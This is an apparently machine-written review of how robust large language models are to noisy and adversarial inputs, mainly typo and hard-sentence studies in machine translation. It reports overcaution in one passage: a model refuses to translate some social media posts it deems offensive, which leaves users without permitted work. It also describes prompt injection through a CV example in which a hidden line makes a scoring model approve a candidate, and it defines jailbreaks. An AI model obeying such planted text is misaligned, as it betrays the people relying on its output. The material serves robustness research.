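# Robustness of large language models to adversarial inputs in translation and safety

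## Adversarial inputs, and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, and people use it by writing requests. The same model should translate a German weather report into English when asked, but refuse to help with a poisoning. Researchers use standard tests for both tasks, for instance a few thousand sentences with reference translations and a list of harmful requests in plain English. A model can do well on both tests and still fail when the input changes. For example, it might leave a storm warning out of the translation because two letters in the weather report were transposed, or comply with a harmful request because a user wrote it in a low-resource language, which, unlike English, has little text available for training.

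Robustness is how little a model's behaviour worsens when its inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile instead of ordinary. An adversarial input is one chosen or built to make a model fail. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the model's training data or usual test inputs, whether or not anyone meant harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example more narrowly, as a modified test sample that makes a model misbehave. That definition would exclude an unmodified sentence that a tester picks because systems tend to mistranslate it, although such a sentence serves the same purpose in a test.

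### How a model comes to translate, and to refuse

To get a translation, a user or an application sends the model an instruction followed by the sentence to translate, all as one string of text. The string may also include a few example translations, and it usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the application's designer. The model then generates the translation piece by piece, predicting each piece from all the text before it.

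Nothing in this procedure firmly separates the words to obey from the words to translate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with database software, which can keep commands and data apart. In its example, a recruitment system asks a model to score a candidate's CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model does. In a prompt injection like this one, a model follows an instruction planted in text it was only meant to process.

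Refusals, by contrast, come from safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes the common method. People compare a model's answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers as they would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, and developers can repeat the cycle with the new answers. Some developers add a separate model of harmlessness, trained on conversations in which testers tried to draw out harmful replies. Because the language model learns its safe behaviour from examples, only testing can show whether that behaviour extends to requests unlike them. Deployed products often have further checks around the model, in which case a test of the product also tests those checks.

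A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and the confusion matters for reading test results. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the developer's restrictions are the target. In a prompt injection the attacker may never touch the system, the user may be the victim, and the planted instruction can be quite harmless in itself. A model that answers a question when it should have translated the question has broken no safety rule. (The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues also recognises a direct form of prompt injection, which the user carries out; the planted kind is their indirect form.)

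### Three kinds of altered input

Random noise comes from a program that changes letters, spaces or words without regard to how the model responds. Naturally unusual text comes from people writing for their own purposes. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) mentions grammar errors, dialects and differences between speakers. Searched-for inputs come from someone who tries many alterations and keeps those that make the model fail. That person may use the model's internal workings, repeated queries or ingenuity to find them.

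Researchers sometimes classify these changes differently. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) groups noise and attacks together as synthetic changes and contrasts them with natural ones. This grouping has some justification, because a model that handles synthetic changes well may not handle natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and often found little or no transfer from synthetic changes to natural ones. Because they studied only image models, their result is only suggestive for language. But grouping noise with attacks hides the difference between accidental errors and a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, which matters more for safety than the difference between synthetic and natural changes.

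An altered input exposes a fault only if the correct answer stays the same. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) formally requires attacks on translation to preserve the meaning of the source sentence while the translation loses it. The paper adds the altered source's similarity to the original (from 0 to 1) to the proportional fall in the translation score, and counts an attack as successful if the sum exceeds 1, meaning that it damaged the translation more than the source. On one French–English system, unrestricted word substitution cut the translation score by 25% but left a source similarity of only 0.73, so it failed with a sum of 0.98. Swapping letters within words cut the score by less, 18%, but left a similarity of 0.88, so it succeeded with a sum of 1.06.

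### Why noise says little about the worst case

An input can be treated as a point in a space with *d* dimensions, one for each number that describes it, such as a pixel value in an image. Suppose a flat boundary at distance *r* separates this point from inputs that a classifier labels differently. An attacker who knows where the boundary lies can move the point straight towards it, which takes a change of size *r*. Random noise moves the point in an arbitrary direction. The squares of the *d* components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*, and only about 1/√*d* of the movement is towards the boundary. The noise must therefore be about √*d* times as large as the attacker's change to flip the label.

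Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for flat boundaries and extended it to boundaries that curve only slightly. In a numerical example with 2,500 dimensions from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier was at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to an adversarial change. By the formula of Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker limited to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions still succeeds with a change of about 10*r*, however large *d* becomes.

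Text does not form a continuous space, and Michel and colleagues note that readers can generally see even a single changed letter, so √*d* is no estimate for a language model. But counting also shows that random tests can miss failures that a search would find. A twenty-word sentence with ten possible replacements for each word has 200 versions with one word changed and 19,000 with two. If exactly one of these 19,200 versions makes the model mistranslate, a tester who draws 100 at random has about a 1 in 190 chance of finding it and will most likely report a perfect average, while a tester who searches well will report a failure.

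Ordinary rewording can make a model's worst performance much lower than its average. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, gave seven models eleven fluent phrasings of each request and estimated how often a model's answer would beat that of a stronger reference model. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, scored 29.18% on average, 9.38% with the worst phrasing of each request and 54.86% with the best. Some of this gap is probably an artefact of noisy grading, because the lowest of eleven noisy grades will fall below their average even when no phrasing is truly worse. Perhaps more importantly, the three Llama models shared the same worst phrasing in only about 2% of cases. A fixed list of inputs that defeated one model may therefore understate the worst case for another, so some testers use adaptive attacks, which they revise in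 response to the model or defence under test.

### Clean scores, declines and success rates

A model's clean score is its score on the unaltered version of a test, and its score under attack is its score on the altered version. Translation scores are usually computed automatically. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference and penalises translations that are too short, but it gives no credit for synonyms or different word endings. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings, so it can reward a good translation that is worded differently from the reference. The two metrics use different scales, so a five-point difference in BLEU is not equivalent to a five-point difference in COMET.

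When there is no reference answer, researchers often use a second language model, called a judge model, to grade the output or decide whether a reply complied with a harmful request. The judge's mistakes carry over into the results, so careful researchers have people check a sample of its verdicts.

There are several ways to compare a clean score with a score under attack. In the invented example below, two models translate the same 100 sentences, first clean and then altered, and a bilingual reader marks each translation right or wrong.

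| | Clean score | Score under attack | Absolute decline | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 48 | 12 points | 20% |
| Stronger model | 90 | 75 | 15 points | 16.7% |

The absolute decline is the clean score minus the score under attack, and the relative decline is that difference divided by the clean score. Which model is more robust depends on the measure. The stronger model loses more points than the weaker one, but it loses a smaller share of its clean score and still gets more sentences right under attack. However, its errors grow by a larger factor, rising 2.5 times from 10 to 25, while the weaker model's rise 1.3 times from 40 to 52.

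*PromptRobust* (2023) argues for the relative measure because absolute drops mislead when models and tasks start from different levels, and Michel and colleagues make the same argument for languages that are easier or harder to translate. The rate in *PromptRobust* turns negative when an alteration helps, whereas Michel and colleagues count any improvement as zero, so with their formula, noise that helps as often as it hurts would still register as a decline. Neither measure allows a fair comparison with a very weak model, because one that guesses at four-option questions scores about 25% with or without noise and so appears perfectly robust.

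An attack success rate should be reported with its denominator. For classifiers, *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) defines the rate as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong under attack. Suppose the stronger model above lost 18 of the 90 sentences it had translated correctly and gained 3 by luck. Its attack success rate is 20%, but its relative decline, which counts the gains, is 16.7%. In jailbreak tests, the denominator may be attempts or requests. If testers make ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and 50 attempts succeed, spread over 40 requests, the rate is 5% of attempts but 40% of requests.

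Relative decline is also a poor measure when the clean score is close to perfect. If a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests in plain form and 90 in altered form, its score has fallen by about 9%, but its harmful answers have risen from one to ten. Safety results are clearer when they report how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Without the second figure, a model that refused everything would look ideal. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a high rate of refusing harmless requests as a possible side effect of safety training.

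### What it means for capability gains to carry over

The claim that gains in capability carry over to robustness can mean that stronger models fail less often on altered inputs, or that their scores drop less from clean inputs to altered ones. A model can easily do better on the first measure and worse on the second. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The stronger model still scores one point higher after the change, but it has lost 14 points against 5, so they would call the weaker one more robust.

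Their remedy is to compare a model's accuracy on altered inputs with what its clean accuracy would predict. They fit a curve β to ordinary models, giving the expected accuracy on altered inputs for each clean accuracy, and define effective robustness as the actual accuracy on altered inputs minus the expected accuracy. They found that better architectures mostly raised accuracy on altered inputs only as much as the curve predicted. This measure is harder to apply to language models because they are trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), which also studies image models, shows that when training data differ, a single clean test can exaggerate effective robustness, and recommends predicting accuracy on altered inputs from several clean tests.

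How robustness is defined can change how a published result is interpreted. Cao and colleagues conclude that scaling up does not improve robustness, because the spread of scores across phrasings rose from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to 15.6 for the 70-billion one (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network). But the average score also rose, from 19.5 to 29.2, so the spread fell from 68% of the average to 53%. A score near zero also has little room to vary, which makes the smaller model look more robust. Their figures show that larger models vary by more points, but not that they lose a greater share of their performance.

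"Stronger" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to model size (the number of parameters) or benchmark capability (the clean score on some set of tests). Capability does not always increase with size. In the same experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google averaged 31.0%, slightly above the Llama model ten times as large. Inverse scaling means that performance falls as models grow, and U-shaped scaling means that it falls and then recovers.

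Reasoning time is another separate variable. Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user or developer can set how much they do this without changing the model. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with meaning-preserving alterations and took the largest drop in score within each of four groups of alterations. These drops averaged 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 and 11.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. However, *Brittlebench* ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and describes the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, so the 5.1-point drop may not hold when GPT-5 has longer to reason.

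## Experiments that add noise to text for translation

Typos are a convenient way to test robustness in translation, because a program can add any number of them, usually without changing the correct translation. Neural translation systems did very badly on these tests in 2017. By 2024 larger models did far better, although the developers of the open ones had not used any technique meant to make them robust to typos.

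### The systems of 2017

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three neural systems on TED talks, translating into English from French, German and Czech. They created artificial errors by swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more, scrambling words partly or completely, or replacing one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard. They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners, and replaced each word with a real misspelling wherever their collection had one. These replacements altered between 40% and 51% of the words in the test sets.

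Noise sharply lowered translation scores. The researchers' own French system fell from 42.5 BLEU on clean text to 17.4 with real mistakes, 10.5 with swapped letters and 8.3 with keyboard errors. Nematus, a widely used system that read words in fragments, fell from 34.2 to 0.6 on German with keyboard errors, so almost nothing in its output matched the reference. These noise levels are high, since few people mistype every word, but the German scores also dropped substantially with small amounts of noise. A native speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled German sentence that the systems failed to translate.

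Training on misspelled text helped mainly with the kind of misspelling used in training. In one of their French experiments, Belinkov and Bisk found that training on keyboard errors raised the score on keyboard errors from 4.3 to 29.8, but the score on real mistakes only from 12.6 to 13.2. They got broader robustness by mixing several kinds of noise in training. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), however, found that artificial errors in training helped considerably when the test text contained many real ones.

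### Four typing errors in eight directions

Peters and Martins (2024; conference version 2025) repeated the exercise with newer systems in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*. They took sentences from FLORES-200, a standard multilingual test set, and translated between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions. They altered 10% to 100% of the words by swapping two adjacent letters, doubling a letter, dropping a letter or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the local keyboard. Safety tests also use random changes like these, but Peters and Martins did not search for the most damaging ones.

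The experiments compared four kinds of system. OPUS is a collection of small models, each trained from scratch for one direction. NLLB is a single translation model covering 202 languages. Tower is a language model that its developers, including Peters and Martins, adapted for translation. GPT-3.5 is OpenAI's general-purpose model, in a version from late 2023. None of the four is a current product, but the comparison is still informative because their scores on clean text were so close.

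To summarise how a system responds to increasing noise, Peters and Martins fitted a straight line to its losses. If *C*(*p*) is the COMET score when a share *p* of the words contain an error, they chose the slope *s* that best fits

*C*(*p*) − *C*(0) ≈ *s* × *p*.

They call *s* the COMET-slope. When *p* is 1, the right-hand side equals *s*, so the slope is the number of points the system would lose if every word contained an error. A system with a slope near zero is robust. They gave COMET the clean source sentence when scoring each translation, so a system got credit for translating what the writer had meant despite the errors.

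These are the results for English to French with swapped letters. The last column multiplies the slope by 0.2.

| System | Parameters | Clean COMET | COMET-slope | Fitted loss with errors in 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.74 | −71.02 | 14.2 points |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.11 | −21.81 | 4.4 points |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.79 | −18.70 | 3.7 points |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 88.83 | −4.46 | 0.9 points |

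OPUS and GPT-3.5 score barely one point apart on clean text, but the fitted gap is more than 14 points when a fifth of the words contain errors. An ordinary benchmark, which uses clean text, would have missed almost all of this difference. Because the clean scores are nearly equal, comparing absolute or relative declines leads to the same conclusion here.

The slope reflects heavy noise more than light noise. A least-squares line through zero gives each noise level a weight proportional to *p*², so if the levels rise in steps of 10%, the three noisiest versions of the text carry nearly two-thirds of the weight. If a system loses most of its quality under light noise and little more after that, the slope will understate how much a few typos reduce quality.

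The effect depended heavily on the type of error. Doubling a letter had little effect on the three larger systems, whose English–French slopes lay between −1.3 and −3.6, probably because every original letter is still there, but OPUS had a slope of −47. Replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key had a larger effect, with slopes of −8.2 for GPT-3.5 and −27.1 for Tower.

GPT-3.5's robustness to swapped letters also depended on the source language. Its slope was between −3.8 and −6.8 in the seven directions that translated from English, German, French or Portuguese, but −20.9 from Korean to English, only slightly better than NLLB's −22.9.

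### Size, tokenisation and undisclosed training

Neither model size nor multilingual training can by itself explain why OPUS declined more than the other systems, although OPUS is by far the smallest and the only one not trained on many languages. Peters and Martins tested both explanations by running the English–French letter swaps on three more multilingual models. NLLB-1.3B, with 1.3 billion parameters, declined about as much as the 3.3-billion version. M2M-1.2B, an older model of almost the same size as NLLB-1.3B, declined nearly as much as OPUS.

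Model size may still contribute. A 600-million-parameter NLLB model did worse than larger NLLB models, though it did better than M2M-1.2B, which is twice its size. The small model was also distilled from a much larger one, meaning it was trained on the larger model's outputs, so these comparisons do not isolate size. Tower is more than twice the size of NLLB but was more sensitive to keyboard errors in seven of eight translation directions. NLLB and M2M differ in several other ways, and Peters and Martins do not identify the cause.

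They also measured how spelling errors affect tokenisation. A tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before the model reads it. It may keep a common word whole but break a misspelling of it into several pieces, so one wrong letter can change all of the model's input for that word. With keyboard errors in every English word, the average number of pieces per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. This fits the idea that errors harm OPUS's translations more because its tokeniser is more sensitive to them.

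The idea does not explain the rest of the ranking. NLLB's count rose least, from 1.40 to 2.20, yet its English–French slope for keyboard errors was three times as steep as GPT-3.5's. Tower's tokeniser cuts even clean Korean words into very small pieces, so far more of the pieces survive a letter swap than with NLLB, but Tower still lost more points than NLLB on swapped Korean letters. Robustness evidently also depends on what a model has learned to do with unfamiliar fragments.

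GPT-3.5 has the most impressive result, but OpenAI has not disclosed its architecture or training data, which Peters and Martins say makes scientific conclusions difficult. The model may be large enough to infer damaged words from context, or it may have been trained on enormous amounts of badly typed text. OpenAI may also have deliberately trained it on noisy requests, or the training data may have included the FLORES sentences, which are public. These explanations predict different results for other languages and other kinds of noise, and the experiment does not show which is correct. The evidence that robustness is a by-product of ordinary training therefore comes from NLLB and Tower, whose gains over OPUS are large but smaller than GPT-3.5's.

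The larger systems also failed in a less visible way. Nematus had copied much of the scrambled German sentence into its output, which any reader would notice. On French with swapped letters, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the noise increased, even though NLLB's translations got considerably worse (its slope was −20.8). A reader who knows no French would have little reason to distrust these translations.

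### Text from social media

Real informal writing contains much more than typos. For *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese and paid professionals to translate them. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) tested translation systems on this collection and lists misspellings, bad grammar, internet slang, profanity and switches between languages among the difficulties.

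Peters and Martins ran their four systems on MTNT. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.5 COMET points, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3, so systems that tolerated artificial typos generally did better on Reddit comments too. OPUS scored 10.2 points lower than on clean FLORES text, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.5 points lower. Most of that drop must come from something other than spelling. Michel and Neubig estimated that 2.18% of the English words in the English–French part of MTNT are misspelled, and on the fitted lines for swapped letters, that much noise would lower OPUS's score by about 1.5 points and GPT-3.5's by about 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two datasets have different sentences and references.

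Familiarity with MTNT's style seems to explain part of the gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5. When Peters and Martins trained OPUS further on MTNT's training sentences, its score rose to 79.4, which closed about half the gap.

Isolating the effect of noise requires a messy and a clean version of the same sentence. MultiLexNorm pairs social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with manually corrected versions. Between 7% and 9% of the words in its English, German and Spanish parts are non-standard. The dataset has no reference translations, so Peters and Martins used a quality-estimation model, which grades a translation using only the source for comparison. They had each system translate both versions, graded both translations against the clean source, and took the difference. From English to German, the messy version's translation scored lower by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower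 and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

The models rank in the same order as with artificial errors, but the gaps between them are smaller. OPUS lost about six times as much as GPT-3.5 on these posts, whereas its slope for swapped letters in the same translation direction was 19 times as steep as GPT-3.5's. The two ratios are only loosely comparable because their scales differ, but artificial typos may well exaggerate GPT-3.5's advantage on real posts.

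*RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) describes a corpus of English Reddit comments that were manually normalised and professionally translated into five languages. Peters and Martins later wrote that they knew of no corpus with a noisy source, a cleaned source and a human translation of each sentence, but RoCS-MT is very close to one.

### What counts as a correct translation

A typo has an intended spelling that the translator can restore, but stretched words such as "gooooaaaal", slang and missing capitals may be part of what the writer wanted to convey. A reference translation reflects one person's choice about whether to keep these features, and a system that handles them differently loses points even if it interpreted the text correctly.

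Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) compared the rules translators followed for four collections of social media text in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*. They distinguished twelve features of informal writing, such as stretched words, acronyms and hashtags, and recorded whether translators had to standardise each one, copy it or find an equivalent in the other language. The rules for RoCS-MT required the most standardisation, and those for PFSMB, a French collection, required the least. The two sets of rules matched on only five of the twelve features.

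These choices can change scores by more than the differences between good systems. On the MMTC collection, NLLB beat two general-purpose language models by up to about 10 COMET points, mainly because many posts began with lists of usernames, which the language models left out. Adding any of the four sets of rules to the prompt for one of those language models, Google's Gemma-2-9B, raised its score by as much as 9 points. Tower's scores hardly changed with any of the rules, so the same instruction may affect one model's score much more than another's.

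Safety training also affected the scores. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate some posts, apparently because it treated them as offensive. On PFSMB, it refused 3% of requests without special rules and up to 8% with rules to preserve profanity. The metric counts an empty answer as zero, so a refusal scores the same as a complete failure to translate.

It is unclear what instructions MTNT's translators were given. *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task* (2019) reports that they were to keep all the noise-related properties of the source. Nishimwe and colleagues excluded MTNT from their comparison because its documentation gives no details of any guidelines, and Peters and Martins describe its references as somewhat clean. Small differences in MTNT scores may therefore reflect style as much as understanding. A metric that doesn't use references avoids part of this problem. However,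 in most of Nishimwe and colleagues' tests, the one that Peters and Martins used for MultiLexNorm gave its lowest scores to the least standardised translations.

Newer models can adapt their style when given instructions. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a judge model rated how well translated social posts suited their audience. Gemma-3-12B scored about one point below NLLB without instructions and 12.5 points above it with them. Understanding the source is still a problem, however. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that even large ones may struggle with slang, newly coined words and tone.

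### Correcting the text before translating it

An application can also run a spell-checker first and translate the result. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google Translate. On text with real mistakes, correction raised the French score from 16.7 to 21.4 BLEU and the German score from 18.6 to 25.0. The French score on clean text was 43.3. The Czech score fell slightly, because the checker often found many possible word endings and Belinkov and Bisk accepted its first suggestion.

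Peters and Martins compared a fast conventional checker with a 1.2-billion-parameter neural corrector. On English–French text with errors in at least half the words, the neural corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points. It helped NLLB and Tower less and made GPT-3.5 slightly worse.

The reason is fairly simple. Correction can win back only what the noise has cost, while the corrector's own mistakes affect every system. On the fitted line, swapped letters in half the words cost GPT-3.5 about 2.2 points, so even a perfect corrector would gain little, and a few wrong guesses are enough to cancel the benefit. OPUS has far more to recover. (Its line puts the loss at that level at about 36 points. A gain of more than 40 suggests that the true loss was larger, and that the 14.2 points fitted for 20% noise may be too low.)

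On MTNT, which has few misspellings to repair, both correctors lowered every system's score by about a point or more. With Tower as the translator, the neural corrector improved 29% of the sentences and made 35% worse. Peters and Martins point out that the correctors were trained on other kinds of text. If the reference translations keep some of the source's informality, a corrector that makes the source more formal would also lower the score. On clean FLORES sentences, the neural corrector lowered scores by at most 0.11 points, so it is a low-risk precaution for a weak system that receives badly typed but otherwise ordinary text.

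### Errors in the instruction

Users also mistype the instructions they give a language model. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) added errors to the instruction but left the source sentence and the language names unchanged. They imitated spelling mistakes, phonetic spellings, learners' phrasing and careless informal writing, and tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, on Czech–Ukrainian, German–English and English–Chinese translation.

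The spelling of the instruction mattered more to translation quality than its phrasing. The correlation between quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original was 0.77 for random letter substitutions, 0.49 for realistic spelling mistakes and 0.18 for a learner's phrasing, where 1 would mean that quality fell steadily as the instruction became less similar. With one of the four base instructions, simplified phrasing was associated with better scores. A correlation does not measure how many points a model loses, however, and the choice among the four instructions affected quality more than most realistic errors did.

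Much of the drop in scores came from text that models added around the translation. When Schmidtová and colleagues read a sample of the outputs, they found that most models had translated a given sentence in much the same way whatever errors it contained. But when the input had errors, models added remarks such as "here is your translation", repeated the source or explained their choice of words, which lowered their scores. A person could ignore the extra text, but a program that publishes the output automatically would include it. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, since its lower scores more often reflected poorer translations.

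Some models also answered in the wrong language more often as the errors increased. COMET can miss this failure because it may give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. However, models often produced valid translations even when no person could read the instructions, apparently because they could guess the task from the language names and the source sentence, which were still legible. The errors came from a program, not real users, and the results cover only English instructions.

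### Newer models

Later work has used newer models, but not always to translate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) included translation of FLORES-200 sentences among the tasks in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. Their program adds typos that imitate typing on each language's own keyboard, more often in long words and never in numbers.

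Typos still lowered translation scores. Gemma-3-4B's score, averaged over four languages, fell from 35.4 with typos in 10% of the words to 29.7 with typos in 70%. Cruder typos, which ignored the keyboard layout, lowered it to 24.2 at the higher rate, so a test with unrealistic errors can make a model look more fragile than it would be in use. Substitutions taken from real Wikipedia edits lowered it further, to 22.5, but some of those edits change a word's meaning, so a faithful translation would differ from the reference. The Gemma models were more robust when translating misspelled English into other languages than when translating misspelled text into English.

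In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on French multiple-choice questions rather than translation. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points when about 5% of the words had missing apostrophes, or when about 10% had missing accents or keyboard errors.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on sets of 100 reasoning problems. Keyboard errors lowered its average accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and by 14.7 with extended reasoning, compared with 8.0 for the older GPT-4o. So newer models and extended reasoning are not necessarily less sensitive to typos. These results may not carry over well to translation, because a misread word can make the whole answer to an arithmetic problem wrong but usually spoils only part of a translated sentence and lowers the score a little.

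## Translation test sets built to make systems fail

Translation systems can also mistranslate correctly spelled sentences, for instance those containing an idiom, a specialist term or a clue that the system overlooks. Standard test sets contain few such sentences, and modern systems translate the rest well, so their scores bunch together near the top of the scale. Researchers call this saturation, and it makes it hard to tell which system is better or where any of them fails. Several groups have therefore looked for inputs that systems mistranslate, including some normal sentences.

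### Saturated tests and harder ones

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in translation between Chinese and English in *HardMTBench*. They ran 22 systems on FLORES-200 (some were the same model with reasoning switched on or off), and a judge model scored each translation from 0 to 100. From Chinese to English, average scores ranged from 87.26 for a small Gemma model to 95.13 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a spread of only 7.87 points.

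To build a harder test, Li and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade about 84,000 existing sentence pairs. It scored each pair for the specialist knowledge it demands (*D*) and for translation difficulty (*F*), and listed its technical terms, from which a formula computed a term density (*T*). They combined the three as

*H* = 0.4*D* + 0.4*F* + 0.2*T*

and kept the pairs with the highest *H* in each of twelve subject areas, such as law, healthcare and history, for a total of 10,000. On this set the range from Chinese to English doubled to 15.74 points. In the other direction it rose from 8.37 to 14.37.

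Much of the extra spread comes from the weaker systems. From Chinese to English, the nine best systems on HardMTBench are within 1.2 points of each other, and the nine best on FLORES are within 1.1, so the harder test gives a buyer almost no extra help in choosing among the leaders. HardMTBench separates the leaders more clearly from English to Chinese, where the nine best are within 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 on FLORES.

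The weaker systems also suffered more as the sentences got harder. Between sentences with a hardness of 55–60 and those with 85–90, the seven best systems dropped from 91.4 to 86.0 and the seven worst from 81.4 to 63.0. In this test, then, the stronger systems were also more robust, whether one counts points lost or the share of the score. (Li and colleagues picked the two groups by their scores on the same sentences, which may exaggerate the contrast a little.)

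A high average can also hide specific mistakes. On educational texts, the systems averaged 90.3 for quality, but their translations contained only 49.5% of the expected technical terms. That measure is strict because it counts valid synonyms as misses.

The organisers of the field's main annual competition, held at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), had already acted on the same problem. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how they developed a way to sample difficult passages, chose more complex source texts and had systems translate whole documents of several paragraphs. The competition covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and people evaluated the translations for half of the pairs.

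The harder WMT texts seem to separate systems well. When Li and colleagues ran their 22 systems on the English–Chinese part, the scores spread over 16.18 points, slightly more than the 14.37 on HardMTBench in the same direction. On their second metric, xCOMET, the range was 25.7 points on the WMT texts and 14.2 on HardMTBench. These figures do not fit their claim that HardMTBench separates systems most widely on both metrics.

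Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) are still dissatisfied with such tests. They present a passage from WMT 2026 as typical, and object that it is easy and that its scores are hard to interpret. Human raters gave four Czech translations of it between 70% and 100%, and an automatic metric gave its highest score to the translation the raters ranked last. Zouhar and colleagues consider most of the errors the raters marked to be matters of taste. This is a little harsh, because the passage seems to describe a racehorse "travelling beautifully", and one translation uses the Czech verb for making a journey, which would be a mistranslation.

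Researchers have looked for harder inputs in three main ways. A program can use gradients to choose which words to replace, a language model can repeatedly rewrite a text after seeing its translation, or people can submit sentences they have seen systems mistranslate.

### Replacing words by gradient

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) presents Adversarial Translation Optimization. The method uses Sentinel, a neural network that reads only the source text and predicts how well systems will translate it. Harder texts get lower scores. The gradient of the score estimates how much it would change if a particular vocabulary word replaced the word at a particular position. With a 17-word sentence and a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, one calculation can rank up to 170,000 replacements. The program tries a sample of the promising ones,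 keeps about 50 versions of the text and repeats the process on each.

Without further limits, this search produces nonsense, and a system's failure to translate nonsense reveals little about it. Kalikman and colleagues therefore penalize text that a grammar classifier rejects. One version of the method adds a second stage that replaces words until the text is more probable under a language model. In one example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" becomes "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The new sentence has a different meaning and needs a different translation, so any drop in quality reflects a comparison between two unrelated sentences.

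The two-stage method lowered the average xCOMET score from 0.93 to 0.82 across 200 English texts, five target languages and three systems. xCOMET is a metric related to COMET that can score a translation from 0 to 1 without a reference. When Kalikman and colleagues instead asked a language model to replace two words with harder ones, the score fell only to 0.86. The search did not query any of the three systems, yet all of them, including the strongest, scored lower on the texts it produced, by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma.

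However, random changes lowered xCOMET scores further than the two-stage method did, for every system in every language. As a control, Kalikman and colleagues replaced two words in each sentence with common words drawn at random, and the average score over the same three systems fell to about 0.75. Spoiling a sentence can therefore cause a large drop, so the figure of 0.82 does not by itself show that the method finds natural sentences that are hard to translate.

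Human raters confirmed that the texts were odd: on a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the originals 4.0 for grammar and 4.4 for plausibility, and the two-stage texts 2.4 and 2.8. The second-stage language model scored the altered texts as no less predictable than the originals, so the search satisfied the automatic measure of fluency without producing text that people found fluent. Human scores for NLLB's translations fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error. The version without the second stage, which replaces only whole words, scored somewhat higher for grammar (2.9) but lowered xCOMET less, to 0.86.

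### Rewriting a text after seeing its translation

In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) began by watching and interviewing seven expert practitioners who were trying to find weaknesses in a translation system. All seven took text from the internet and edited it. When they found a small error, six kept changing the same text to provoke a bigger one.

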